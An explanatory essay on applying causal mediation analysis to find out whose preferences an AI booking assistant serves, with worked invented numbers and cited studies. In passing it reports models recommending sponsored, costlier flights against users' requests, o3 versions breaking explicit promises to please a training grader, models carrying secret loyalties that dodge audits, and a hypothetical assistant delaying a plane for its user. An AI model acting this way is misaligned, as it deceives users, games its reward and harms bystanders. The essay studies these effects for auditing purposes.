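# Using mediation analysis to find out whose preferences an AI system serves

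## The question, and the causal terms it needs

Mediation analysis is a branch of causal inference, the part of statistics that deals with cause and effect. It separates an effect into the parts produced by different routes. Medical researchers use it to estimate, for instance, how much of a drug's benefit comes from lowering blood pressure and how much from other effects of the drug. It might also help show whose wishes an AI system's behaviour carries out, which is often unclear because many parties put their wishes into the system.

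Suppose a flight-booking website offers an assistant built on a large language model, a program trained on a great deal of text to produce more text. A user asks for the cheapest suitable flight on a given day, and the assistant recommends one that costs nearly twice as much as another suitable flight. The user does not know that the airline selling the recommended flight pays the site a commission on every ticket. A user who found out would want to know whom the assistant is working for. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) put 23 language models in roughly this position, and 18 of them recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time.

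The obvious answer, "the airline", may be only partly right. The site may have told the model to favour that airline, or the model may have received a list of flights with that one at the top and followed its order. The airline might also be famous and praised by travel writers for decades, in which case the model could have recommended it without anyone paying. These explanations point to different parties and call for different remedies, but the recommendation looks the same under all of them.

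### Where preferences enter a language model

Some preferences enter a model during training and stay in it wherever it is used. The earliest belong to the people who wrote the training text. Developers first train the model to assign high probability to the text in a very large collection, which *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (Dobriban, 2025) describes as pages crawled from the internet along with Wikipedia, scientific papers and books. The model becomes, to some degree, likely to express what those writers praised or took for granted.

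Next, raters compare or score the model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgments. Further training then pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly, so this stage introduces the raters' preferences, mixed with whatever guidelines their employer gave them.

The developer has its own preferences and writes many of them down. Anthropic does this for its Claude models in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long document that it says "plays a crucial role in our training process". OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which OpenAI describes as a target to train toward in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), while acknowledging that its production models do not yet fully reflect it. These documents are good evidence of what a developer wants, but weaker evidence of what its model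 does.

Other preferences influence the model while it is in use. The operator, the business that deploys the model in its own product, usually states its preferences in the system prompt, which is the instructions the model receives before the user's message. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) reports that system prompts take precedence over what users type, and that most platforms tell the model to conceal them. A few lines in a system prompt can change the model's output a great deal. When xAI's chatbot Grok produced hate speech in July 2025, the company blamed unauthorised changes to its system prompt.

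Advertisers can pay to place a message beside the answer or to influence the answer itself. ChatGPT's ads are meant to be the first kind. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) describes labelled ads, separate from the answer, that the company selects using the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the user's past interactions with ads. By October 2026, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The company is also testing what its *Reimagining advertising with AI* calls Sponsored Agents, which users can talk to after clicking an ad. On the booking site, by contrast, the airline's money influences the recommendation itself, through the operator.

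The user's message is the only one of these inputs that the user writes. It contains the request and often some hints about budget or taste. Changing it can have a large effect, as in *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), where a short addition to the message sharply cut sponsored recommendations.

During a conversation, the model may also receive search results, documents or the output of other programs, which belong to nobody in particular. Askell and colleagues want Claude to treat any instructions in this material as information, not as commands. That is a sensible rule against a web page containing a hidden instruction. It gives less protection against a ranked list of flights, because the list contains no instruction to refuse and looks like plain data, even though someone's preference has already shaped it.

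Anthropic and OpenAI have both published an order of authority in which the developer generally outranks the operator and the operator outranks the user. That order sets out who should prevail in a conflict, but finding out who actually prevails in a particular product requires a causal investigation.

### Cause as intervention

The sponsorship is a cause of the recommendation if changing the sponsorship, while leaving alone everything that does not depend on it, would change the recommendation at least some of the time. Deliberately making such a change is called an intervention. Dobriban gives a small example from work on gender bias by Kotek and colleagues, who gave a model the sentence "The doctor called the nurse because he was late", asked who was late, and then repeated the test with "she" in place of "he". Since nothing else in the input differed, any shift in the probability of the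 answer "nurse" came from changing that word.

An experimenter can vary some expression of a preference, such as a line in a system prompt, a rule in a training document or a batch of raters' verdicts, but can't directly change the preference itself, such as an airline's wish to sell tickets. The variable the experimenter changes is the treatment, S, which is 0 for the baseline and 1 for the alternative. On the booking site, S = 1 means that the operator has a sponsorship deal with the airline, and S = 0 means that it has none. The outcome, Y, is the behaviour the experimenter measures. Here Y = 1 if the assistant recommends that airline's more expensive flight, and Y = 0 if it recommends anything else. The flight is on sale either way, so Y is defined even when S = 0.

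For a single conversation, Y(1) is the value Y would take with the deal in place, and Y(0) is the value it would take without the deal. These values are called potential outcomes, and textbooks such as *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) introduce them early. The effect of the deal on this conversation is Y(1) − Y(0). It equals 1 if the deal turned the recommendation towards the sponsor, 0 if it made no difference, and −1 in the unusual case where it turned the recommendation away from the sponsor.

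The trouble is that the conversation happens under one setting only, so one of the two values stays unseen. A doctor cannot rewind a patient. An engineer can at least rerun the same request with the deal switched off, which is a real advantage of studying software. Even so, a language model ordinarily draws its output at random from a probability distribution, and a second run may differ from the first when nothing has changed. The practical course is to run many conversations under each setting and compare averages:

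total effect = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

E stands for the average over conversations. Because Y is always 0 or 1, E[Y(1)] is the share of conversations in which the assistant would recommend the flight if the deal were in place. The effect is called "total" because it includes every route by which the treatment affects the outcome. Dobriban defines this effect for a language model on its own, with an original prompt and an altered prompt as the two settings.

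### Graphs, mediators and confounders

A causal graph is a diagram of which variables affect which. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first affects the second by some route that does not pass through the other variables in the graph. *NextQuill* (2025), a method for personalising language models, starts from a graph with one arrow from the user's characteristics to the response and another from the prompt to the response. It treats the effect of the user's characteristics on the response as preference.

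Leaving an arrow out is a bolder claim than drawing one, since it asserts that an effect is absent. OpenAI's statement that ads "do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you" amounts to a graph with no chain of arrows from advertisement to answer. TechInformed's *OpenAI begins testing ads in ChatGPT in the US* offers partial support, citing the company as saying that ads run on separate systems from the chat model. Separate systems would block an effect inside the conversation, but not a slower one through training if a company came to reward answers that bring in revenue. OpenAI responds to that possibility by pointing to a commitment in the Model Spec to optimise responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue. This commitment is a statement of intent, so whether the arrow is missing still needs to be tested.

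The booking site needs a third variable. Before the assistant writes anything, a separate ranking program sorts the available flights and hands the list to the model. Let M = 1 if the program lists the airline's dearer flight first, and M = 0 if it puts the flight lower down. A deal gives the site a reason to move the flight up, so S affects M. The order of the list sways the model, so M affects Y. A variable that the treatment changes, and that in turn changes the outcome, is a mediator. The whole graph is small:

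S → M → Y, together with S → Y

The separate arrow from S to Y stands for the system prompt. Once the operator has a sponsor, it adds a line to the prompt asking the model to favour that airline's flights. The operator's preference therefore reaches the model in two ways, as that instruction and as the order of a list.

M(1) and M(0) are the positions the flight would have on the list with and without the deal. Y(s, m) is what the assistant would recommend if someone set the deal to s and the list position to m, overriding the ranking program. When nobody interferes with the list, the outcome under a deal is Y(1) = Y(1, M(1)).

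Interventions matter because observation alone can mislead. Suppose a site's records show that the assistant recommends sponsors' flights far more often than other flights. Famous airlines may be more likely to buy sponsorships. They also appear often in the training text, so a model may favour them even without sponsorship. Fame would then be a confounder, a common cause that makes sponsorship and recommendation correlated even if neither affects the other. Wu and colleagues prevented this by choosing the sponsoring airlines at random in each trial, so that an airline's fame could not affect whether it was a sponsor. A confounder can also affect both the mediator and the outcome. For example, a convenient departure time may both move a flight up the list and lead the assistant to recommend it, and randomising the sponsor does not remove this confounding.

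### The booking example in numbers

The figures below are invented. They apply only to users who ask for the cheapest suitable flight, so the request is constant and there is little reason on the merits to recommend the more expensive flight. Suppose the site tosses a coin for each conversation to decide whether the deal is in force, and that no confounder affects both the flight's place on the list and the recommendation.

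| | No sponsor (S = 0) | Sponsor (S = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the ranking program lists the flight first (M = 1) | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Probability of a recommendation when the flight is lower down (M = 0) | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Probability of a recommendation when the flight is first (M = 1) | 0.4 | 0.8 |

To get the share of recommendations under one setting of S, weight the probability of a recommendation at each list position by how often that position occurs:

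E[Y(s)] = P(M(s) = 0) × E[Y(s, 0)] + P(M(s) = 1) × E[Y(s, 1)]

Without a sponsor the flight is lower down in 80% of conversations and first in 20%:

E[Y(0)] = 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 + 0.08 = 0.16

With a sponsor it is lower down in 30% and first in 70%:

E[Y(1)] = 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.06 + 0.56 = 0.62

The total effect is 0.62 − 0.16 = 0.46.

The site with a deal recommends the more expensive flight to about 62 of every 100 of these users. Without the deal, it would have recommended that flight to about 16. So at most 16 of the 62 would have received the same advice anyway, and the sponsorship changed the recommendation for at least 46. A user cannot tell from a single recommendation which group they are in.

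The 0.46 shows that the sponsor's money has a large effect on what the assistant recommends, but not where to intervene. If the operator stopped the deal from affecting the ranking program, the line in the system prompt would remain. If the developer trained the model to disregard such lines, the flight would still be listed first in 70% of conversations, and the order would still influence the model. In the table, the deal works through both routes. It raises the chance that the flight is listed first from 0.2 to 0.7, and it also raises the chance of a recommendation by 0.1 when the flight is lower down and by 0.4 when it is first. Because those last two amounts differ, dividing the 0.46 between the routes will take some care. The question is how much of it goes through the ranking program and how much through the model's own reading of the system prompt.

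## What it takes for a system to serve someone's preferences

Showing that a sponsor's money changes a recommendation is not yet showing whom the assistant serves. Getting from one to the other takes an argument with three premises:

1. A system that serves a person would behave differently, in the direction the person wants, if the person's preferences were different.
2. Causal effects measure that dependence.
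3. Where two sources want different things, the system serves the one whose preferences have the larger effect.

If all three hold, the booking assistant serves the airline more than the user whenever the deal changes its recommendation more than the user's request for a cheap flight does. But there are objections to all three, and only a weaker claim can be defended.

### Tracking what a person wants

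The idea that serving someone means responding to what they want resembles the philosopher Robert Nozick's view that a person knows something only if they would not have believed it had it been false. Someone who watches a recording of last year's tennis final, thinking it is live, may correctly believe that a certain player has just won again, but they don't know it, because they would have believed the same thing had the player lost. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) applies this test to machines, chiefly autonomous weapons. It argues that a system is under meaningful human control only if it "tracks" the relevant facts and the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, so that its behaviour would have changed to fit had those reasons been different.

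They illustrate the point with an image classifier that appeared to tell wolves from huskies. It was detecting snow, which was in the background of most wolf pictures and none of the husky ones. Its answers were right, but it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. In the same way, a user may be delighted with a recommendation that had nothing to do with what they asked for.

A smoke alarm is an awkward case because it serves the people in the house, yet goes off over burnt toast even when they want it to be quiet. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow for such cases, because the reasons a system tracks may be those of a designer or legislator instead of the user. The alarm tracks the wishes of the engineers and regulators who decided how much smoke should set it off. It serves the residents in another sense, by protecting their interests. The first premise is therefore plausible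 as an account of what it takes to carry out someone's preferences, but not of what it takes to do them good.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target, and that an AI system should instead meet the standards appropriate to its role, such as those of a good assistant. This claim about how systems should behave leaves open whose preferences a given system actually follows. But one of the paper's arguments makes that question harder to answer. People construct their preferences from other reasons and values, and revise them as circumstances change. A user who wants the cheapest flight may stop wanting it after learning that it leaves at five in the morning.

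The assistant might even change the user's preferences itself. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) cites research on systems that maximise engagement, which have an incentive to shift users' preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy. An assistant that talked a user into the sponsored flight and then booked it would be satisfying a preference it had caused. To avoid this problem, the analyst can fix the preference at a stated time, such as before the conversation starts, and ask whether the behaviour depends on that preference. The answer may differ with the time chosen.

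Swindlers present another problem, because they pay close attention to what their victims want. A swindler might offer government bonds to a cautious investor and a gold mine to a gambler, when neither investment exists. The pitch changes to suit the victim, but the swindler keeps the money either way. A test that measured only the pitch would count the victim as served, so the outcome measured has to be something the victim cares about. Similarly, an assistant could describe the sponsored flight as "great value" to thrifty users and "the comfortable choice" to everyone else. Its wording would then depend on the user's preferences even though its choice of flight depended on the sponsor's. Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020), in *AI loyalty*, give a milder real example in news feeds, which may put time spent and advertising revenue ahead of users' desire for true and useful information.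 Such a feed has to follow its users' tastes closely to hold their attention.

Even with a well-chosen outcome, behaviour alone cannot show which of two parties a system serves when both parties want the same thing. If the sponsored flight is also the cheapest, recommending it suits both the airline and the user. *Behind the Prompt* (Dastidar, 2026), which draws on some 370,000 posts by 47,000 AI agents on a social platform, argues more generally that a hidden instruction from the person who set up an agent could have produced any of its outputs, so a single action does not reveal whose intention lies behind it. Telling the parties apart requires an intervention that makes their preferences conflict, so that we can see which preference the behaviour follows.

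### Serving and resembling

Much of the research on whose values language models express has instead compared the models' answers with people's. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) put nearly 1,500 multiple-choice questions from American opinion polls to nine models and compared the answers with those of 60 demographic groups. For each question, they calculated how far one distribution of answers would have to shift to match the other, counting a shift from "a great deal" to "not at all" as longer than a shift to the neighbouring option. They divided this distance by the largest possible distance and subtracted the result from 1. They then averaged the results over all questions to get a score from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match.

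OpenAI's base model davinci scored between 0.768 and 0.792 for resemblance to five political groups, from very conservative to very liberal, and it was closest to moderates. The scores for text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained further using human feedback, ranged from 0.661 for the very conservative to 0.721 for liberals. The later model resembled every group less, but the drop was smallest for liberals.

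In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) applied the same measure to newer models, using 144 questions from a survey of 66 countries. GPT-5 had the highest average score, at 0.86. DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese company developed, came closest to the United States and Chile, at about 0.90 and 0.89. Its score for China was 0.82 when the questions were in English. The researchers suggest that this is because there is a great deal of English and Spanish text on the internet. The scores don't show that DeepSeek built its model to serve Americans and Chileans.

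Whether a system serves someone depends on how its behavior would change if that person wanted something else, which a resemblance between its answers and their opinions doesn't show. To test this, an experimenter has to change the opinions that go into a model and see whether its answers follow. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) did so in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, using poll questions that Santurkar and colleagues had collected. They kept the questions on which the majority answers of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, differed. From these they built 11 training sets, in which one group's share of the answers rose from none to all in steps of a tenth.

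The models' answers followed the mixture in the training data. On questions that the training covered, the answers exaggerated it, turning a modest majority in the data into a larger one. On other questions, the answers shifted in the same direction, but less. When the models reasoned before answering, they exaggerated the mixture less, but their answers still depended on it.

This is good evidence that a group's recorded opinions can cause a model's answers, but weaker evidence that the model serves the group. A Republican who tells a pollster that guns should be easier to buy has expressed a preference about gun laws, but may still want an assistant to set out both sides, or to talk only about flights if its job is to book them.

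A model can also represent a group accurately but make little use of that representation. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, found places inside the open model Mistral-7B where the arrangement of demographic groups matched real differences in the groups' survey answers, with correlations of up to 0.63. But replacing the whole identity stated in the prompt changed the model's predictions of survey answers by less than 2% of their error.

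### A preference and the message that expresses it

The second premise, that causal effects measure dependence on a person's preferences, overlooks the difference between what a person wants and what they tell the system. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) divides delegation to an AI system into three steps: a person works out what they want, they convey it to the system, and the system acts on it. Each step can go wrong. In one example, Tim tells his phone to "call Jon" at 11 p.m. He means his brother, who is listed in his contacts as "Jonathan", but the call wakes his boss. An experimenter who replaced "Jon" with "Jonathan" would find that the message had a very large effect, even though Tim's preference had not changed.

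Changing a prompt is likewise not the same as changing what a developer wants. A developer that really wanted different behaviour might retrain the model, rewrite the guidelines for its raters and filter the output, as well as editing the prompt. An experiment on the prompt alone would then understate how much the behaviour depends on the developer. It can also overstate it. The unauthorised edits to Grok's prompt, on xAI's account, changed its behaviour sharply with no change in what the company wanted. As a graph, the relation is

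preference → message → behaviour

with further arrows from the preference to the behaviour that bypass this particular message. The message is a mediator, and varying it measures only the last arrow in the chain.

An experiment by OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research gets closer to the preference. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models learn to please the grader, the automated process that scores their output in training, instead of doing what users or developers intend. Normally the grader rewards what the developer intends, so both kinds of model behave identically. The researchers therefore trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, these preferences are swapped.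 The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

The experiment used versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded completion, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. The leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded in both cases, so the model was following the grader's preference. An earlier version was much less sensitive to what the grader rewarded, breaking the promise 40% and 24% of the time.

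Putting the grader's preference in the prompt would have been far less work, but the researchers expected that a model might disbelieve such an odd statement, or recognise it as a test and do whatever it thought the tester wanted. They trained the model on documents to avoid both problems. The treatment was the model's belief about what OpenAI's leadership wanted, while the leadership's actual view of honesty stayed the same across conditions. A belief about a preference is not the preference itself, but it is closer to it than an instruction is, because someone who serves another person well will often act on what that person wants without being told.

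An analyst can treat the effect of changing a message as the effect of changing a preference by assuming that, if the source had wanted something different, it would have sent the changed message and done nothing else that matters. This assumption is sometimes reasonable. Varying the sponsorship deal, for example, changes both the system prompt and the order of the list, so it captures more of the operator's preference than editing the prompt alone. But nobody can say what the millions of people who wrote the training text would have written if they had wanted something else.

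The analyst also has to know which direction a person wants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite work by Armstrong and Mindermann on inferring preferences from behavior. Without further assumptions, what people do is compatible even with the absurd hypothesis that they are trying to frustrate their own preferences. The analyst has to bring in some view of what the person wants, because it can't be inferred from the effect.

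### Comparing two sources

The remaining premise is that the system serves whichever source has the larger effect. This premise is the most tempting because it turns a vague question into a comparison of two numbers. The table below extends the invented booking figures to users who do not mention price. Each entry is the share of conversations in which the assistant recommends the sponsor's more expensive flight.

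| | No sponsor | Sponsor | Effect of the sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No price request | 0.30 | 0.70 | +0.40 |
| Request for the cheapest suitable flight | 0.16 | 0.62 | +0.46 |
| Effect of the request | −0.14 | −0.08 | |

The sponsor and the user each move the rate in the direction they want. The sponsor raises it by 0.40 or 0.46, depending on what the user asks for, an average of 0.43. The user's request lowers it by 0.14 without a sponsor and by 0.08 with one, an average of 0.11, so the sponsor also reduces the request's effect by 0.06. From these averages, the assistant appears to serve the airline about four times as much as it serves the user.

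The factor of four depends on how the user phrased the request. Suppose the user had instead written "I will not pay a penny more than the lowest fare", and this lowered the rate to 0.05 without a sponsor and 0.20 with one. Those are reductions of 0.25 and 0.50, or 0.375 on average. The sponsor's effect would be 0.40 without the request and 0.15 with it, or 0.275 on average. The user's request would now have the larger effect, even though the model and the deal are the same. The operator could reverse the result again by writing a more forceful line in the system prompt, so comparing the effects means little unless the changes that produce them are comparable.

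A small effect may also mean that the assistant was already doing what the user wanted. For example, an assistant might assume that everyone prefers a low fare and, without a sponsor, recommend the expensive flight at a rate of 0.16 whether or not the user mentions price. The request would then have no effect in the no-sponsor column, but users who care about price and forget to say so would be better off than with the assistant in the table.

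The swap that Højmark and colleagues used is a good way to make changes comparable. On the booking site, the experimenter could take two airlines, A and B, with similar flights at the same fare. In half the conversations, the operator's prompt would favour A and the user's message would favour B, in matching words. In the other half, these preferences would be reversed. If the model already favours A, that helps the operator in one half and the user in the other, so it largely cancels out of the average. Højmark and colleagues also ran the comparison on trivial matters of coding style, such as whether to use double quotes, where neither choice is much better than the other. Over the o3 training run, the grader's influence relative to other authorities tended to grow, while comparisons that left the grader out changed comparatively little.

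Even when two preferences are worded alike, the stakes can differ. A fare difference may be a week's wages to the user and negligible to the airline, and measuring effects on the recommendation will not reveal this. Everyday judgments of who caused what do not provide a common scale either. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked people about stories in which an AI system hacks bank accounts. When the story included a developer, people rated the user as less of a cause, but their ratings of the AI did not fall. Such ratings behave like shares of blame, but causal effects need not, because an outcome can depend heavily on two sources at once.

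The ranking of sources can also change with the outcome. *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026) tests 17 open-weight models as personal agents on a platform whose interests differ from the user's, varying one pressure at a time. The platform's requests for data and the user's rules about consent mattered most, and the ranking of options mattered less. An agent could therefore resist a slanted list of flights and still hand over its user's passport number. A small average effect also does not show that a model never serves a source, because the model may do so only in rare circumstances, like the models in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), which favour a particular actor only under a private activation condition.

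### Loyalty and the interests of everyone else

When people ask whom an assistant works for, they usually mean more than even a well-matched comparison can show. Aguirre and colleagues call an AI system loyal to the extent that its design minimises conflicts of interest, discloses those that remain and puts the user's interests first. Two booking sites could have the same sponsorship effect of 0.46, but if one tells its users about the commission and the other hides it, only the second fails on disclosure. Aguirre and colleagues also distinguish poor decisions that earn the system's creator a kickback from those that result from nobody specifying the user's interests well enough. They acknowledge that a user's "best interest" is hard to measure and that one user may have several conflicting interests.

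Lange ties loyalty even less closely to behaviour, treating it as a duty that the developer, or whoever else controls the system, owes to users who have come to rely on it. Lawyers call this a fiduciary duty, like the one trustees owe to the people whose money they manage. A trustee can breach it by taking on a conflict of interest, even if no money is lost. On this view, a developer that lets engagement figures shape its assistant may have a conflict of loyalty before any user is harmed. Measuring the assistant's recommendations could not settle whether the developer has such a conflict, although a large effect in the sponsor's favour would be a good reason to investigate.

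A system can also affect people who are neither its user nor its sponsor. Korinek and Balwit call a system directly aligned when it pursues the goals of its operator, meaning whoever creates and controls it. They call it socially aligned when it pursues the goals of society, taking into account everyone it affects. Direct alignment fails in their example of a man who leaves race out of the data for a résumé-screening program to avoid bias, but whose program picks up race from names and addresses. In another example, a man builds a recommender that succeeds in keeping people on a social network, and he keeps running it after learning that it is increasing political polarisation. His system is directly aligned but socially misaligned. A booking assistant that pushes the sponsored flight may likewise be doing what the site wants while serving the user badly.

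Giving the user more influence does not guarantee a better result for society. Aguirre and colleagues discuss a scenario from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a man has accidentally double-booked dinner with his wife and a visiting secretary-general. His assistant solves the problem by delaying the secretary-general's plane. The user's preference has an enormous effect, but the delay harms everyone else on board. Society also has no single preference for an experimenter to vary. Korinek and Balwit instead use a partial ranking, made up of the choices on which people broadly agree, and count a system as socially aligned if it does not go against that ranking. Comparing the effects of two sources does not test whether a system meets this standard, because the standard is about outcomes.

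A narrower version of the original argument holds for a given outcome that the sources care about, a defined set of conversations, and a specified change in what each source expresses. If changing one source's input moves the outcome in the direction that source wants, the behaviour follows that source's expressed preference, to that extent and in those conversations. If two sources conflict and the changes are comparable, the source with the larger effect has more influence over that outcome. On the booking site, one can say that the deal raises recommendations of the sponsor's flight by 46 percentage points among users who asked for the cheapest flight. Saying that the assistant works for the airline would also require knowing what the operator intended and what it told its users.

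## Controlled, natural direct and natural indirect effects

The sponsorship deal's effect of 0.46 comes partly from the flight's higher place on the list and partly from the line in the system prompt. To measure the effect of the line by itself, an analyst has to switch the deal on without letting it change the list. The analyst can either put the flight in the same place on every list or give each conversation the list it would have had without the deal. These two methods measure different effects and usually produce different numbers.

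### Setting the mediator, or leaving it as it was

Putting the flight in the same place every time gives the controlled direct effect, which is the effect of the treatment when the mediator has one chosen value, m, in every case:

CDE(m) = E[Y(1, m)] − E[Y(0, m)]

Giving each conversation its no-deal list yields the natural direct effect:

NDE = E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]

M(0) can differ between conversations because, even without a deal, the ranking program would list the flight first for some users and lower for others. Y(1, M(0)) is what the assistant would recommend if its prompt contained the sponsor's line but the ranking program had sorted the flights as if there were no sponsor. This is a cross-world counterfactual, meaning it combines values from two incompatible settings of the treatment, so estimating it requires extra assumptions.

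The idea comes from epidemiology. *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (Robins and Greenland, 1992) tried to separate an exposure's direct effect from the effects relayed through an intermediate variable. Robins and Greenland called the quantity above the "pure" direct effect, as *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects* (Robins and Richardson, 2010) recounts. The computer scientist Judea Pearl adopted their definition and renamed it "natural". *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) explains the difference between controlled and natural effects with the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients on the drug tend to take aspirin, which may affect the disease or change how well the drug works.

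A doctor deciding whether to encourage aspirin during treatment needs the controlled direct effect, which is how much the drug helps if every patient takes a certain dose of aspirin, or if nobody takes any. Pearl calls this question prescriptive because the doctor intends to set the aspirin level. The manufacturer is thinking of removing the drug's side effect, headaches, and wants to know whether the drug would still work. Patients on the improved drug would take as much aspirin as they did before treatment, which for some is a lot and for others none, because people also get headaches for other reasons. This question is descriptive, and the natural direct effect answers it.

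The natural direct effect can be zero even when a controlled direct effect is positive. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when on a drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero because it keeps aspirin use as it would be without the drug, and the drug does nothing without aspirin. The controlled direct effect is positive when the patient is assumed to take aspirin either way.

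### Why an indirect effect has no controlled version

Holding the list constant blocks the route through the ranking program and leaves the route through the prompt. An analyst can't block only the prompt route this way, because the arrow from S to Y has no variable on it to hold constant, and holding S constant would also stop the list from changing. For this reason, Pearl had earlier treated indirect effects as having no operational meaning.

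The solution is to keep the treatment where it is and move the mediator to the value it would have taken under the other treatment:

NIE = E[Y(1, M(1))] − E[Y(1, M(0))]

This is the natural indirect effect. The sponsor's line stays in the prompt throughout, and only the list changes, from the one the program would have produced without the deal to the one it produces with it. Pearl's own version keeps the treatment at 0 instead:

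E[Y(0, M(1))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]

In the drug example, this means withholding the drug from all patients but letting each take as much aspirin as they would have taken with the drug. Any improvement must then come from the aspirin. In another of Pearl's examples, a firm considering whether to hide a decision from a competitor needs the natural direct effect, which leaves out the competitor's reaction. If the firm is instead considering a bluff, where the competitor reacts to a decision the firm hasn't carried out, it needs the indirect effect.

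### The discrimination test

Courts in employment cases also have to work out what a decision was responding to. Bethlehem Steel dismissed Cathy Carson, who was white, during her probationary period, and she claimed it was because of her race. The trial court thought she had failed at the first step of her case because the company had replaced her with another white employee. In 1996 a federal appeals court rejected that reasoning. According to the opinion in FindLaw's *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel Corporation*, the central question is whether the employer would have done the same if the employee had been of a different race "and everything else had remained the same".

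The judges gave the example of a firm that keeps white workers who rank in the top half of its staff, but black workers only if they rank in the top quarter. If the firm dismisses a black worker who falls between the two cut-offs, it has discriminated, and hiring another black worker afterwards does not undo that. Carson still lost, having argued that a black colleague deserved dismissal more than she did. The court replied that it had to decide whether the real reason was race, not whether the company had chosen well.

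Pearl uses this test to define the natural direct effect. In a hiring example, the treatment is an applicant's sex, with men as the baseline, and the mediator is qualifications. The natural direct effect is the change in men's hiring if employers treated men's applications as though they came from women. Pearl's indirect effect is the change in men's hiring if men had the same distribution of qualifications as women. Only the direct effect is in dispute in court, because the law allows an employer to respond to qualifications. A policymaker may care about both. In *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation* (Pearl, 2014), the direct effect corresponds to making hiring decisions gender-blind, and the indirect effect to removing inequality in education or job qualifications.

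The same test can miss a sponsor's influence on the booking assistant. Suppose an auditor asks whether the assistant would have recommended this flight if the airline had not been a sponsor and everything else had remained the same. If "everything else" includes the order of the list, the test treats the flight's place on the list like a qualification, even though the deal helped to put it there. A site could pass by leaving sponsors out of its system prompt while its ranking program favoured them. An auditor has to decide which influences are legitimate before measuring anything, because the formula does not specify this.

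### Dividing the 0.46

In the booking example, the controlled direct effects for a flight lower down the list (m = 0) and a flight at the top (m = 1) are

CDE(0) = 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1

CDE(1) = 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4

The sponsor's line has four times as much effect when the flight is already at the top. The treatment and the mediator interact when, as here, the treatment's effect depends on the mediator's level. Columbia Public Health's *Causal Mediation* explains that with interaction, each level of the mediator has its own controlled direct effect, while without interaction all the direct effects are equal.

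The natural effects need the rate of recommendation for each combination of prompt and list. Without the deal the program lists the flight first in 20% of conversations, and with the deal in 70%. Combining the sponsor's prompt with the no-deal list gives

E[Y(1, M(0))] = 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32

and combining the ordinary prompt with the deal's list gives

E[Y(0, M(1))] = 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.31

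Both calculations rely on the earlier assumption that no confounder affects both the list and the recommendation. With the two rates from the original example, they fill a small table:

| | List as it would be without the deal | List as it would be with the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt without the sponsor's line | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| Prompt with the sponsor's line | 0.32 | 0.62 |

The total effect runs diagonally, from 0.16 to 0.62. Going down the left-hand column and then along the bottom row gives

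NDE = 0.32 − 0.16 = 0.16

NIE = 0.62 − 0.32 = 0.30

which add up to 0.46. The natural direct effect is an average of the two controlled effects, weighted by how often the flight would take each position without the deal: 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.16.

There is another way to get from 0.16 to 0.62, along the top row and then down the right-hand column. The list now changes while the prompt has no sponsor's line in it, and the line arrives afterwards:

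indirect effect with the treatment at 0 = 0.31 − 0.16 = 0.15

direct effect with the list as under the deal = 0.62 − 0.31 = 0.31

These also add up to 0.46. But the ranking program's share of the effect was 0.30/0.46, or 65%, in the earlier calculation, and is now 0.15/0.46, or 33%. The site has not changed, and both calculations are correct.

### Where the missing 0.15 goes

The difference between the two answers comes from the interaction, which is easiest to see by writing the probability of a recommendation as a formula:

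E[Y(s, m)] = 0.1 + 0.1s + 0.3m + 0.3sm

The sponsor's line adds 0.1 by itself and a first-place listing adds 0.3 by itself. When both are present, there is a further 0.3. The deal makes a first-place listing more likely by 0.5, so the list contributes 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 without any help from the prompt. With the line in the prompt, the same change to the list also brings in the extra term, which adds another 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. The 0.46 therefore has three parts:

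- 0.16 from the line in the prompt, with the list left as it would have been
- 0.15 from the change in the list, with no line in the prompt
- 0.15 that appears only when the deal changes both

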